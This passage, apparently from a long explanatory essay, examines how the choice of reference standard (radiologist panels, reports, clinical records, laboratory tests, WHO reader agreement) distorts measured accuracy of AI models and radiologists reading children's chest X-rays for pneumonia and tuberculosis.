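The model scores four points higher than the radiologist even though it makes twice as many mistakes. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the model is marked correct on every film that both it and the reference get wrong. The radiologist is marked wrong on the 95 films where the radiologist is right and the reference is wrong. A radiologist who never made a mistake would score 90%, the same as the model.

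The general formula is:

Measured accuracy = 1 − own error rate − reference's error rate + 2 × share of films that both get wrong

With these numbers, the model scores higher than the radiologist if it makes more than 30 of the reference's 100 errors. If its errors were unrelated to the reference's, it would share about 10 of them and score 82%, and the radiologist, who is the more accurate reader, would score higher.

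A model can easily share many errors with the reference if its training labels came from the same source as the test labels. Training teaches the model to match its labels, including the wrong ones. Scattered mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of films, but the model can learn a consistent one. Suppose the people who labelled the training films tended to mistake a large thymus for pneumonia. The model would learn to do the same. If those people also labelled the test films, the model's answer would be marked correct, and a radiologist who recognized the thymus would be marked wrong. The Guangzhou collection is open to this problem because the same process produced both sets of labels, apart from a third person's check of the test set.

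The Cambridge results contain a possible example. D-POOL, a network trained on six public collections, had an AUC for consolidation of 0.88 against the image labels and 0.75 against the report labels. After further training on labels that software had extracted from Cambridge reports, its AUC fell to 0.85 against the image labels and rose to 0.78 against the report labels. It seems to have come to agree more with the reports and less with the image readers, though the changes are small enough to be partly chance. Both scores rose for most of the other networks given this extra training.

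However, models don't always score higher when they are tested on the same kind of labels they were trained on. The 34 models had a mean AUC for consolidation of 0.77 on the image labels and 0.71 on the report labels, although most of them were trained on reports. A likely reason is that some of the report labels depend on the patient's history, which can't be seen in the image.

The bias can also favour radiologists. They share training and habits, so a panel looking at the same films will miss many of the same faint pneumonias as the radiologists it is judging. If the radiologist in the example shared 40 errors with the reference instead of 5, they would score 93%, more than the model.

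### Partial remedies

The most direct remedy is to have the test films labelled by people who had no part in labelling the training films, preferably people from another hospital. Duggan and colleagues did part of this. Some of their films had also been used to train models in another study, but different radiologists had labelled them for that study. A new panel removes mistakes specific to the first labellers, but not those any radiologist would make from the same film. Two independent panels also let researchers measure how far the "right answer" depends on who labels the films.

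Adjudication, in which a panel or a senior radiologist settles disagreements, can recover findings that a vote would lose. But it can also turn one person's opinion into the official answer. In Cambridge, the first consultant labelled 44 images positive for atelectasis and the second labelled 165. The final counts of positive, uncertain and negative labels exactly match the second consultant's, which suggests that the senior radiologist sided with the second consultant every time. Scored against those labels, the first consultant would have a sensitivity of at most 27%. The senior radiologist may well have been right, but it is hard to call the result a consensus.

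Researchers can also report results against two references. The 2020 study of normal and abnormal films scored its human readers against both the panel's vote and the original reports. The choice of reference matters less if the same side, AI or radiologists, scores higher on both. If the higher scorer changes with the reference, readers need to know which reference fits the question they care about.

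Combining sources to set the right answer can hide how much one depends on another. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024), three radiologists voted on each film after seeing the original report and the patient's history. They had more information than a panel that sees only the images, but their vote was not independent of the report. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026), readers used a CT scan to decide whether an abnormality was present, then recorded whether it was visible on the radiograph. This separates findings that the AI missed from those that the film didn't show. However, few children with suspected pneumonia have a CT scan, because it uses much more radiation than an X-ray.

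Keeping the uncertain labels helps too. In Cambridge, the final image labels included 248 marked "uncertain", compared with 80 in the reports. Studies handle these labels differently. *Ran Score* (2026) had six radiologists label reports independently, required at least four to agree, and excluded uncertain cases. *RoentMod* counted uncertain labels as negative.

These choices can change a score considerably. Suppose a test set has 60 clear pneumonias, 120 clearly normal films and 20 uncertain ones. A model flags 57 of the pneumonias, 6 of the normal films and 10 of the uncertain ones.

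| Uncertain films | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 95% | 95% |
| Counted as pneumonia | 84% | 95% |
| Counted as normal | 95% | 89% |

Anyone can work out all three rows if the researchers publish the uncertain labels. Publishing only the first row may make the model look better than it is on the films where a doctor most needs help.

### REVEAL-CXR and current practice

REVEAL-CXR, a benchmark from the Radiological Society of North America, shows how teams now combine reports, AI and expert panels. *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. The team started with 13,735 chest radiographs and their reports. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller model sorted these into 12 categories, such as airspace opacity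 and pleural effusion.

The team then chose 1,000 studies, and three from a group of 17 chest radiologists reviewed each one. The radiologists saw the images and the AI's suggested labels but not the reports, and marked whether they agreed with all of the labels, most of them or none. Only 381 studies had at least two radiologists who agreed with every label. From these the team picked 200, favouring rare findings and patients with several findings. It released 100 and kept the other 100 secret for testing models, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

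This reference combines both sources. A label has to come from a report and then be accepted by most of a panel looking at the image. The panel should catch many of the errors that software makes when it reads reports, and it clearly didn't accept every suggestion, since it rejected 619 of the 1,000 sets of labels. But a radiologist may be more likely to accept a suggested label than to think of it unprompted. Wei and colleagues argue that because three radiologists check each study, accuracy shouldn't suffer. They didn't compare the method with radiologists labelling the same images without suggestions, so the size of any such effect is unknown. Keeping only the studies where readers agreed also changes which cases are in the test.

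Wei and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62 for whether radiologists accepted the suggested labels, but this overstates their agreement because it compares each radiologist with a majority vote that includes that radiologist's own vote. When the other two disagree, the third decides the majority and so always matches it. Three people flipping coins would each match the majority of the three 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. Of the 12 findings, airspace opacity, the one most relevant to pneumonia, had the lowest kappa, at 0.48.

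REVEAL-CXR is also an adult benchmark in practice. Only 5 of its 200 patients are listed as under 40, so a high score on it would be very weak evidence that a model reads children's chest X-rays well.

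## Can the clinical record serve as ground truth?

A child's hospital record includes much that a panel can't see on the X-ray, such as the fever, blood tests, antibiotics and recovery. Researchers who base their reference standard on the record hope to learn whether the child really had pneumonia.

### How a record becomes a label

A four-year-old comes to hospital with a fever and a cough. The X-ray shows a faint pale patch, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, and the child goes home two days later. A research team could label that X-ray in at least five ways.

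To decide from the clinical record whether a child had pneumonia, a research team could search for diagnosis codes, which hospitals attach to each stay for billing and statistics. A child whose stay was coded J18.9, pneumonia of unspecified cause, would count as a case. The team could instead read the discharge letter, but the doctor may have written "probably viral, pneumonia not excluded", and someone would have to decide whether to count that as a case. The team could also count any child who got antibiotics for a chest infection. If it relied on laboratory results, a child with pneumonia would probably count as negative, because blood cultures seldom find the bacteria in childhood pneumonia. It could also use later imaging such as a CT scan, but a child who recovers in two days is unlikely to have had any.

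So the same film could be positive by code and by treatment, doubtful by letter, negative by laboratory result and unlabelled by later imaging.

### What happens when the answer rests on more than the film

The best example of a broader reference standard comes from a study of adults. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, tested a neural network on 200 patients over 65 in Geneva and 230 adults in Paris, all with suspected pneumonia. Every patient had a chest X-ray and, within hours, a CT scan. A panel of experts later judged whether each patient had pneumonia, using all the images, the laboratory results, the clinical findings and the patient's later progress.

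The team had trained the network on public collections whose labels came from radiologists' routine reports. Its AUC was 0.985 on films held back from those collections, but 0.74 in both cities when measured against the panel's diagnosis. A meta-analysis of earlier studies, which had used radiologists' readings as the reference, had reported an AUC of 0.99.

Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that weak reference standards made earlier models look better than they were. That is probably part of the explanation, but the patients also differed from those in earlier studies. The median age in Geneva was 84, and about 60% of the films showed bedridden patients, which makes the images poorer. The team does not report how the network scored against radiologists' readings of the same 430 films, which would be needed to isolate the effect of the reference standard.

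The study also compared the network with doctors. These are the shares of patients that each classified correctly:

| | Geneva | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Radiologists, X-ray | 75.5% and 71.0% | 70.9% |
| Network, X-ray | 71.0% | 72.6% |
| Radiologists, CT | 79.0% | 89.6% |

The network did significantly better than the emergency physicians, even though the physicians had access to the patients' clinical information. It did not differ significantly from the radiologists. In Geneva, 133 of the 200 patients had pneumonia, so calling every patient positive would have been correct 66.5% of the time, which is also better than the emergency physicians did.

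In that last result, the network and the radiologists were less evenly matched than their AUCs suggest. Each doctor's reported AUC equals the average of that doctor's sensitivity and specificity, which is what a single yes-or-no answer gives. The network's AUC uses its full range of scores, which gives it an advantage. Calculated the same way as the doctors', the network's AUC in Geneva would be 0.69, compared with 0.78 and 0.73 for the two radiologists. In Paris, the ranking depended on how the team classified "possible" pneumonia. When the team counted it as pneumonia, the network did significantly better than the radiologist.

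Still, the radiologists also did much worse against the panel's diagnosis than a score of 0.99 would suggest for a good reader. Some pneumonias don't show clearly on an X-ray, and some pale patches aren't pneumonia, so neither a person nor a program can get every diagnosis right from the film alone, a limit that doesn't show up when the reference standard is also made from the film.

### When the film helped make the diagnosis

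The panel in Geneva and Paris had seen the X-rays and CT scans before it decided on the reference answer. Researchers call this incorporation bias, because the test under study is part of the evidence for the answer it is scored against. The bias probably helped the CT readers most, since the panel was likely to trust the CT scan over the X-ray when the two conflicted.

The problem can be much worse in ordinary hospital records. A doctor sees a pale patch on the X-ray and writes "pneumonia", or sees a clear film and writes "viral infection". A researcher who later tests a model against those diagnoses is partly testing whether it agrees with the doctor's reading of the X-ray.

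Suppose 300 of 1,000 children with a fever and a cough truly have pneumonia. Their films show a pale patch in 240 cases and look normal in the other 60. Of the 700 children without pneumonia, 70 have a pale patch for some other reason, such as a partly collapsed lung. A model flags every film with a patch and no others. The table gives the model's measured performance if the record is always right, if doctors follow the film in half of the 130 cases where it is misleading, and if they follow it in all 130.

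| What the record reflects | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The true diagnosis | 80% | 90% |
| The film, in half of the misleading cases | 90% | 95% |
| The film, always | 100% | 100% |

The model is the same in all three rows. In the middle row, doctors recorded pneumonia in 305 children, and the model flagged 275 of them. In the bottom row, the model looks perfect even though it misses one in five cases of pneumonia. This is the shared-error problem again, but here the errors come from the limits of the X-ray rather than from misreading.

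Incorporation bias can help radiologists as well as models, since it favours whichever side reads films most like the doctors who wrote the diagnoses.

Researchers can't simply hide the X-ray from the panel, either. Hofmeister and colleagues point out that the definition of pneumonia requires both clinical findings and a new abnormality on an image. Without the X-ray, the panel would need another image, such as a CT scan, which few children will have had.

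### Unequal tests and billing codes

Sicker children get more tests, so their diagnoses are more reliable. Researchers call it differential verification when some patients' diagnoses come from thorough testing and others' from a quick judgement.

A clinical record that misses mild cases can make a model look better at finding pneumonia and worse at ruling it out than it is. Suppose 200 children have pneumonia, half of them severely and half mildly. Doctors investigate the severe cases closely and confirm 90 of the 100. They confirm only 30 of the 100 mild cases and record the rest as colds. A model detects 90% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones, whether or not the doctors confirmed them, so its true sensitivity is 75%. Among the 120 confirmed cases it finds 99, so its measured sensitivity is 82.5%. It also flags 51 of the 80 children whose pneumonia went unrecorded, and each of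 these is wrongly counted as a false alarm.

The remedy is to give everyone the same tests, as the Geneva and Paris studies did with CT. A team working from old records can't do that, so it can only report how many children had each test and check whether the result changes among those with the fullest work-up.

Hospitals also don't choose diagnosis codes to answer research questions. Under US coding rules, a hospital can code an inpatient's "probable pneumonia" at discharge as pneumonia, while an outpatient clinic must code the symptoms instead. Two children with the same illness and the same X-ray findings can therefore get different labels because one of them was admitted. A code also applies to the whole stay, so a child who arrives with a broken leg and develops pneumonia on the fourth day may have a pneumonia code and a clear chest X-ray from the first day.

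Treatment is also an unreliable label. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they can't rule out a bacterial infection, and an unclear X-ray is one reason they do so. Recovery after antibiotics is weak evidence that the infection was bacterial, because children with viral infections usually recover too.

### The pneumothorax study: found by code, kept by report

A study from Taipei illustrates these choices. In *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot could find a pneumothorax (air around the lung) on X-rays of patients under 18.

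The team started with every patient at one hospital who had a diagnosis code for pneumothorax between October 2014 and June 2025. Two emergency paediatricians checked each record and kept the patient only if the radiology report explicitly named a pneumothorax and the film fitted the report. They dropped poor images, patients with other lung disease, and films showing a chest tube or other device. Excluding films with chest tubes was wise, because doctors treat pneumothorax with one, and a model could learn to look for the tube instead of the pneumothorax. These exclusions left 190 cases, which the team matched by age and sex with 190 films that had been read as normal.

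Two radiologists then labelled all 380 films without seeing the reports or knowing which group each film came from, and a third helped settle disagreements. The radiologists could reject a pneumothorax that the original report had wrongly named, but they could not add cases that the original radiologist had missed. The reports on those films recorded no pneumothorax, so the team would never have selected them as cases.

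A test set built from a hospital's reports would be useless for comparing a model with the hospital's own radiologists. If 250 films show a pneumothorax and the radiologists report 200 of them, their sensitivity is 80%. A model that finds 150 of those 200, plus 30 of the 50 that the radiologists missed, has a sensitivity of 72%. But only the 200 reported cases remain in a set built from the reports. On that set, the radiologists score 100%, as they would however many they had missed, and the model scores 75%, with no credit for its 30 extra finds.

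Wang and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT with human readers, which they list as a limitation. ChatGPT-5 found 57% to 61% of the cases, depending on how the question was worded, and correctly identified 96% to 98% of the normal films as normal. Neither telling it that it was an experienced paediatric radiologist nor switching to ChatGPT-5.2 two months later made a significant difference.

Size mattered far more. ChatGPT-5 found 18% to 22% of small pneumothoraces and 75% to 79% of large ones, using the American definition of small as a gap of less than 3 cm at the top of the lung. The cases missing from the set are probably mostly small, because those are the ones radiologists overlook. The set has 60 small and 130 large cases. If the reports had missed another 60 small ones and ChatGPT-5 found 18% of them, including them would lower its sensitivity with the plainest question from 57% to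 about 48%.

The patients' median age was 16.8 years, and nine in ten were male. Lung collapse without injury is common in this group, but their chests are similar to adults', so the results are weak evidence about toddlers.

### Tuberculosis: the same program against different answers

Childhood tuberculosis (TB) lets researchers compare reference standards directly, because a laboratory can sometimes identify the bacteria without anyone looking at an X-ray. But children carry few of the bacteria and rarely cough up a good sample, and laboratories confirm only 7% to 40% of cases of TB in children's lungs, according to *From gaps to progress* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). A negative test therefore doesn't rule out TB.

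Researchers usually sort children into three groups. "Confirmed" means that a laboratory found the bacteria, and "unlikely" means that the child doesn't meet the criteria for TB. "Unconfirmed" covers children with at least two of four signs: suggestive symptoms, contact with an infectious person, improvement on TB treatment, and an X-ray that looks like TB. Counting the X-ray as one of these signs reintroduces incorporation bias.

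CAD4TB, a program Delft Imaging developed for adults, has been through several such tests. Palmer, Seddon and colleagues tested it on 80 films of young children in South Africa, retrained it on 445 others and tested it again (*Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, 2023). A panel of paediatricians who saw only the films provided the retraining labels. Edem, Nkereuwem and colleagues tested the unmodified program on 724 children in The Gambia (*Accuracy of CAD4TB (Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis) on paediatric chest radiographs*, 2024). Carvalho, da Silva and colleagues, some of them Delft Imaging employees, tested the unmodified program on 179 children in Brazil (*Contribution of artificial intelligence to the imaging diagnosis of pediatric pulmonary tuberculosis*, 2026). The table gives the AUC against each reference.

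| | Panel's reading of the film | Laboratory confirmation | Clinical diagnosis, with or without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and colleagues, before retraining | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Palmer and colleagues, after retraining | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Edem and colleagues | not reported | 0.70 | not reported |
| Carvalho and colleagues | not reported | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Retraining improved CAD4TB's agreement with the paediatricians (p = 0.0016), whose readings were also its training labels. The evidence that it improved TB detection is weaker, because the gains against the other two references were smaller and not statistically significant. But only 22 of the 80 children had confirmed TB, so the statistical tests could easily have missed a real improvement.

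The result even depended on which paediatrician's answers Palmer and colleagues treated as correct. When they used the first paediatrician's answers, the retrained program did as well as the second paediatrician, but when they used the second's answers, it did worse than the first. Someone reporting only one of these results could truthfully write that the program matched a human expert or that it didn't, depending on which they chose.

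In the Brazilian study, CAD4TB's AUC was surprisingly lower against the clinical diagnosis than against laboratory results. The clinical diagnosis came from a points system in which an X-ray typical of TB contributes 15 of the 30 points needed, so incorporation bias should have raised the AUC. CAD4TB flagged 13 of the 25 confirmed cases but at most 8 of the 36 unconfirmed ones. One possible reason is that children with enough bacteria to show up in a laboratory test also tend to have more visible disease. Children can also get points for contact with a TB patient, a positive skin test or poor nutrition, none of which a program can detect on an X-ray. The margins of error for the two AUCs overlap, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

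Human experts show the same pattern, though. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues, 2025), experienced readers who saw only the films identified 46% of confirmed cases in Spain and 31% in Mozambique, where only ten children had confirmed TB. When the researchers added unconfirmed cases, these figures fell to 38% and 19%. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that up to 15–20% of children with confirmed TB have a normal X-ray. A program that misses half of the confirmed cases may therefore be reading the films about as well as anyone could.

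### What a statistical repair can and can't do

In The Gambia, CAD4TB detected only 11 of the 58 confirmed cases at the maker's recommended threshold, a sensitivity of 19%, while correctly clearing 99% of the other children. Edem and colleagues worried that laboratory tests were too unreliable a reference, so they also used latent class analysis, which treats the true diagnosis as unknown and estimates it from how several tests agree. The tests were bacterial culture, a genetic test called Xpert, and CAD4TB itself. With this method, CAD4TB's estimated sensitivity rose to 43% or 50%, depending on the assumptions.

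The analysis seems to have raised the estimate of CAD4TB's sensitivity mainly by treating some of the positive laboratory results as false positives, rather than by finding sick children whom the laboratory had missed. It estimated that only about 5% or 6% of the children had TB, fewer than the 8% with a positive laboratory test. CAD4TB was also one of the three tests used to estimate who had TB, so its own results helped set the standard for judging it. The higher figures may be closer to the truth, but they depend on the statistical model as well as on the children's test results.

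Others who cite the work can easily miss this distinction. Yang and colleagues give the program's sensitivity for confirmed TB in children as 43% to 50%, but the correct figure is 19%.

*Multi-view deep learning framework for the detection of chest X-rays* (Capellán-Martín, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues, 2025) describes pTBLightNet, a model trained on about 114,000 adult films and then adapted to children, using side views as well as frontal ones. Its AUC was 0.903 in internal testing and 0.682 in external testing. These figures shouldn't be taken as its accuracy at diagnosing TB, because the model's task is to identify films that are compatible with the disease. The team also checked the model against laboratory confirmation and clinical case definitions, which is good practice.

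*Evaluation of AI-based computer-aided detection* (Min, June 2026) reports a test of qXR, a commercial program, in a version its maker had optimized for children. On X-rays of 665 children with TB symptoms in four African countries, the program reached an AUC of 0.76 against the consensus of three radiologists. Min concludes that it is "not yet ready for clinical use". A higher AUC would only have shown closer agreement with radiologists, who miss more than half of confirmed cases according to the Spanish and Mozambican evidence.

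### The examination is uncertain too

Laboratory tests can rarely confirm pneumonia, so the clinical record depends heavily on what a doctor hears and sees at the bedside. *Reliability of Physical Examination Findings in Youths Diagnosed With Pneumonia* (Hooli, Reeder and colleagues, 2026) measured how repeatable those findings are. Two clinicians independently examined each of 252 children within an hour of each other at seven US emergency departments, according to *Study Finds Common Physical Exam Findings Unreliable for Diagnosing Pneumonia in Children* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026).

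Clinicians did not reach the researchers' preset threshold for acceptable agreement on any exam finding. They agreed most on wheezing (kappa 0.50) and on retractions, where the skin pulls in between the ribs with each breath (kappa 0.49) (HealthDay, *Physical exams may not reliably diagnose pediatric pneumonia*, 2026). They agreed less on crackles and faint breath sounds, two of the classic signs of pneumonia.

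Some of this disagreement may reflect real change, because a child's breathing can sound different after an hour or a dose of medicine. The study also looked at single findings in children who all had a diagnosis of pneumonia, so it didn't measure how often two doctors would disagree about the diagnosis itself. But a label that depends on one doctor having heard crackles is unreliable. US guidelines recommend diagnosing pneumonia from the examination, without a routine X-ray, in otherwise healthy children who can be treated at home.

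The examination is also not always independent of the film. In an earlier study of the same kind, summarized by NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers wanted clinicians to examine each child before learning the X-ray result, but 71% of the first examiners and 63% of the second already knew it. A doctor who has just seen a pale patch at the base of the right lung may listen harder there and record crackles that they would otherwise have missed. To use clinical findings as independent evidence, researchers need to have them recorded before the film is available, which a team working from old records can no longer arrange.

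## What happens when radiographs are chosen by how far readers agreed?

Clinical records and laboratory tests leave many cases of pneumonia uncertain, so some researchers have written stricter rules for reading the X-ray. The World Health Organization (WHO) did this for vaccine trials. Studies that follow its rules often record which films the readers disagreed about, and Chen and colleagues used those records to test a model separately on clear and disputed films.

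### The WHO categories

A WHO working group set up in 1997 sorted children's chest X-rays into a few categories. The main one is primary endpoint pneumonia (an endpoint is the outcome a trial counts). It requires either fluid around the lung or consolidation, which is a dense or fluffy pale area that fills all or part of a lobe. "Other infiltrates" covers fainter shadows, such as a lacy pattern or small patches. A film with none of these is classed as normal, and one too poor to judge is classed as uninterpretable.

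Mahomed, Fancourt and colleagues (2017) later made the rule for consolidation more exact in *Preliminary report from the World Health Organisation Chest Radiography in Epidemiological Studies*. The pale area must be at least as wide as one rib at the back of the chest plus the gap next to it.

These rules favour specificity over sensitivity because false positives do more harm to a vaccine trial than missed cases do. Suppose a vaccine prevents 30% of bacterial pneumonias, so that 100 children fall ill in an unvaccinated group and 70 in a vaccinated group of the same size. If loose reading adds 50 false cases to each group, the counts become 150 and 120, and the vaccine seems to prevent only 20%. If strict reading misses half of the true cases, the counts become 50 and 35, and the estimate is still 30%, though less precise. Similarly, Chen and colleagues report that a pneumococcal vaccine's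 measured efficacy against pneumonia on X-ray rose from 20.5% to 30.3% when researchers re-read the trial's films by the WHO's rules.

A doctor treating a sick child has the opposite priority, because a missed pneumonia may go untreated. Mahomed and colleagues say that the working group did not design the definitions for treating individual patients.

Even with shared rules, readers differed widely. In *Standardized interpretation of paediatric chest radiographs for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Cherian, Mulholland and colleagues had 20 radiologists and clinicians read 222 films from Israel and South Africa. One reader found primary endpoint pneumonia on 8% of the films and another on 61%. The majority's answer became the reference, and a small panel decided the close cases. These 222 films are the original WHO set.

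### How PERCH labelled its films

Chen and colleagues trained their model on X-rays from the Pneumonia Etiology Research for Child Health (PERCH) study. PERCH enrolled 4,232 children under five in hospital with severe or very severe pneumonia in Bangladesh, The Gambia, Kenya, Mali, South Africa, Thailand and Zambia. *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia* (Fancourt, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) describes how the study labelled its 4,172 X-rays.

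| Stage | Films | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers from a panel of 14 | 4,172 | 1,814 | 2,358 |
| Two of four arbitrators | 2,358 | 1,144 | 1,214 |
| Discussion between those two arbitrators | 1,214 | All, after discussion | None |

The arbitrators were radiologists, most of them very experienced with the WHO's method. They gave their own answers without seeing the earlier ones, and learned what those were only if the film went to discussion.

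Under the final labels, 1,075 films had primary endpoint pneumonia, 993 had other infiltrates, 1,692 were normal and 412 were uninterpretable. "Normal" describes only the film, because every child was ill enough to be in hospital.

### The model on clear and disputed films

Chen and colleagues, from the drug company Merck and two universities, started with a network trained on adult X-rays from CheXpert and trained it further on PERCH. They tested it on the original WHO set and a second WHO set of 209 films. The table gives the AUC for each category, excluding uninterpretable films.

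| Test films | Primary endpoint pneumonia | Other infiltrates | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERCH, cross-validation | 0.928 | 0.780 | 0.897 |
| PERCH, 150 agreed films | 0.944 | 0.810 | 0.896 |
| PERCH, 150 disputed films | 0.859 | 0.741 | 0.788 |
| Original WHO set, 120 high-agreement films | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.995 |
| Original WHO set, 88 low-agreement films | 0.845 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| Second WHO set, 203 high-agreement films | 0.996 | 0.935 | 0.974 |

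On the high-agreement films in the WHO sets, the model could reach about 95% sensitivity and specificity for primary endpoint pneumonia. On the low-agreement films, both fell to about 77%. A team that tested only on high-agreement films would report that the model misses about one pneumonia in 20, but it misses nearly one in four on the low-agreement films. This is another example of the spectrum effect, with reader agreement as the measure of difficulty.

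The AUC for primary endpoint pneumonia was 0.977 on the two WHO sets combined, higher than the 0.928 on PERCH. A model usually does worse on films from a new source. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher AUC to the larger share of high-agreement films in the WHO sets, about 79%.

The share of films with high agreement can't be the whole explanation. In the original WHO set, only 58% of the interpretable films had high agreement, while in PERCH either the readers or the arbitrators agreed without discussion on 72%. Yet the model did better on the original WHO set as a whole, with an AUC of 0.952.

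A likelier reason is that "agreement" meant different things in the two sets. In the original WHO set, a film counted as high-agreement if more than two-thirds of 20 readers gave the same answer. In PERCH, only two readers had to agree, which can easily happen by chance. When PERCH's arbitrators rechecked 184 films on which the first two readers had agreed, 55 ended up with a different label. The model's AUCs fit this explanation. They were much higher on the WHO's high-agreement films than on PERCH's (0.993 against 0.944) but about the same on the disputed films (0.845 against 0.859).

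### Did the model train on its own test films?

The WHO project behind the second set wanted films that experts agreed on, which is sensible for teaching. *Training physicians in India to interpret pediatric chest radiographs* gives the cut-off as agreement by more than 66% of an expert panel. Another problem with the set is that 176 of its 209 films came from PERCH, the same study that supplied the training data.

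Chen and colleagues never say they removed these films from training, and their numbers suggest they didn't. They held out 300 of PERCH's 3,760 interpretable films for testing and trained on the other 3,460. Fourteen of the 176 shared films were uninterpretable, leaving 162 that the model could have trained on. Each of the model's ten versions used nine-tenths of the training films, so a typical version would have trained on roughly 135 of the 162, with their answers. Unless the paper leaves out a step, this is data leakage, and the AUC of 0.996 is weak evidence of how well the model would do on new children.

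Leakage doesn't explain the high score on the original WHO set, though, because those films date from 1998 to 2000, more than a decade before PERCH began. The 0.952 for that set is therefore a better estimate of the model's performance outside PERCH than the combined 0.977.

### Beating readers on films they disagreed about

Chen and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the model "still outperformed human assessments" on low-agreement images. To test this, they set aside the 150 disputed PERCH films, 50 from each category, and retrained the model on the remaining 3,610. Each disputed film had four human readings, two from the first readers and two from the arbitrators. They plotted these as four points on the same graphs as the model's curves, using the final label as the right answer. On average, the model did better than all four readings in every category.

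But a film could get into this group only if its first two readers disagreed and its two arbitrators then disagreed as well. At most one reader in each pair can match the final label, so the readers' average accuracy can't exceed 50%, however good they are. The arbitrators averaged 46%, because on 89 of the 1,214 films they discussed, they settled on an answer that neither had given at first.

Choosing radiographs by how far readers agreed can be misleading. Suppose two readers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly on 90% of 1,000 films, a model does so on 80%, and all of their errors are unrelated.

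| | All 1,000 films | 820 films where the readers agree | 180 films where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reader right | 900 (90%) | 810 (99%) | 90 (50%) |
| Model right | 800 (80%) | 656 (80%) | 144 (80%) |

The model makes twice as many mistakes as either reader, but on the disputed films it leads both by 30 points.

### Does merging the categories loosen the limit?

Choosing radiographs by how far readers agreed affects the results by an amount that depends on the question. PERCH had five possible answers because it separated consolidation alone from consolidation with other infiltrates. Chen and colleagues merged these two into primary endpoint pneumonia. In 171 of the 1,214 disputes between arbitrators, this was the only difference, so both arbitrators could be right once the categories were merged.

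Excluding the uninterpretable films leaves 1,062 disputed films. If both arbitrators were right on 171 of these and only one was right on each of the other 891, their average accuracy would be 58%.

The limit is even looser in the graphs because they treat one category at a time. If one arbitrator says "normal" and the other says "other infiltrates", they disagree about the film but agree that it doesn't show primary endpoint pneumonia. Fancourt and colleagues list how often each pair of answers occurred, so one can calculate the highest average accuracy the arbitrators could have reached on each question. The last three rows use the 836 disputes in which neither arbitrator called the film uninterpretable.

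| Question | Highest possible average |
|---|---|
| Which of PERCH's five answers? | 50% |
| Which of Chen and colleagues' three categories? | 58% |
| Primary endpoint pneumonia or not? | 82% |
| Normal or not? | 74% |
| Other infiltrates or not? | 64% |

The 150 films on the graphs had a different mix of categories, so these limits are only a rough guide to them. In all three categories, the readers were at a disadvantage unrelated to their skill. Still, the model's lead on primary endpoint pneumonia is harder to dismiss than its lead on other infiltrates, where the readers had little chance of scoring well.

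In a related analysis, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on the 2,698 agreed films and then tested it on all 1,062 disputed ones. It matched the final label on 637, or 60%, which is barely above what the arbitrators could have averaged at best. It matched 73% of the normal films, 66% of those with primary endpoint pneumonia and 42% of those with other infiltrates. (The paper says that agreement was highest for primary endpoint pneumonia, but its own table puts normal films first.)

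Always answering "primary endpoint pneumonia" would have matched only 37%, so the model did learn something from clear films that helped with disputed ones. Counting the two abnormal categories as one raises the model's match to 74%, but calling every disputed film abnormal would have matched 70%.

### Why test on disputed films at all?

Disputed films are the ones people want help with. PERCH needed 14,274 readings for its 4,172 films, counting each discussion as one reading, and a model that could replace the arbitrators would save much of that work. It would also apply the same standard throughout a study, whereas PERCH's first readers agreed about consolidation on 82% of films in the first ten months of reading and on 75% after that.

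Chen and colleagues intend the model for epidemiology, not for diagnosing patients, and only for children already diagnosed with pneumonia. A vaccine study can tolerate some errors on hard films, as long as they are equally common in vaccinated and unvaccinated children and don't change over the years.

This is a good reason to measure the model on disputed films, but it doesn't make the comparison with the original readers fair. The final labels on these films are also the least certain in PERCH. If the four arbitrators had been equally influential, each one's first answer would have matched about 25% of the discussed labels. One arbitrator's matched 34%, and another's matched 15%. A model that matches these labels is therefore partly matching the views of the more persuasive arbitrators.

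### A fairer test

A fair comparison would use new readers who took no part in labelling the films. They would read the same disputed films as the model, and the researchers would score both against the same final labels. Two new readers could both be right about a film. The test should also include agreed films in their usual proportion, since a reader or a model in a real study would face both kinds.

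In PERCH, arbitrators gave fresh readings of 184 films on which the first two readers had agreed. The first two readers match the label on every one of these films because their shared answer became the label. The arbitrators matched it only 64% of the time on average across the five answers. For primary endpoint pneumonia alone, they had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 95%. These figures would be a much better human benchmark for the agreed films than the original readings. Researchers would need a new panel for the disputed films.

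### The same films, with the readers ahead

*Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations* (Mwaniki, Kamanu and colleagues, 2022) also used PERCH films but did not select them by agreement, and its human readers were more accurate than its best model. The model chose the right one of the five answers on 61% of its test films, while the median accuracy was 67% for the first readers and 76% for the arbitrators.

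Mwaniki and colleagues point out that this comparison favoured the readers, whose own answers had helped to set the labels. The first two readers agreed on about 44% of films, so they were automatically right on those. To reach an overall accuracy of 67%, a reader would need to be right on only about 42% of the rest. The same reader could therefore score 100%, 67% or about 42%, depending on whether a team used the PERCH films on which the first two readers agreed, all the films, or only those on which they disagreed.

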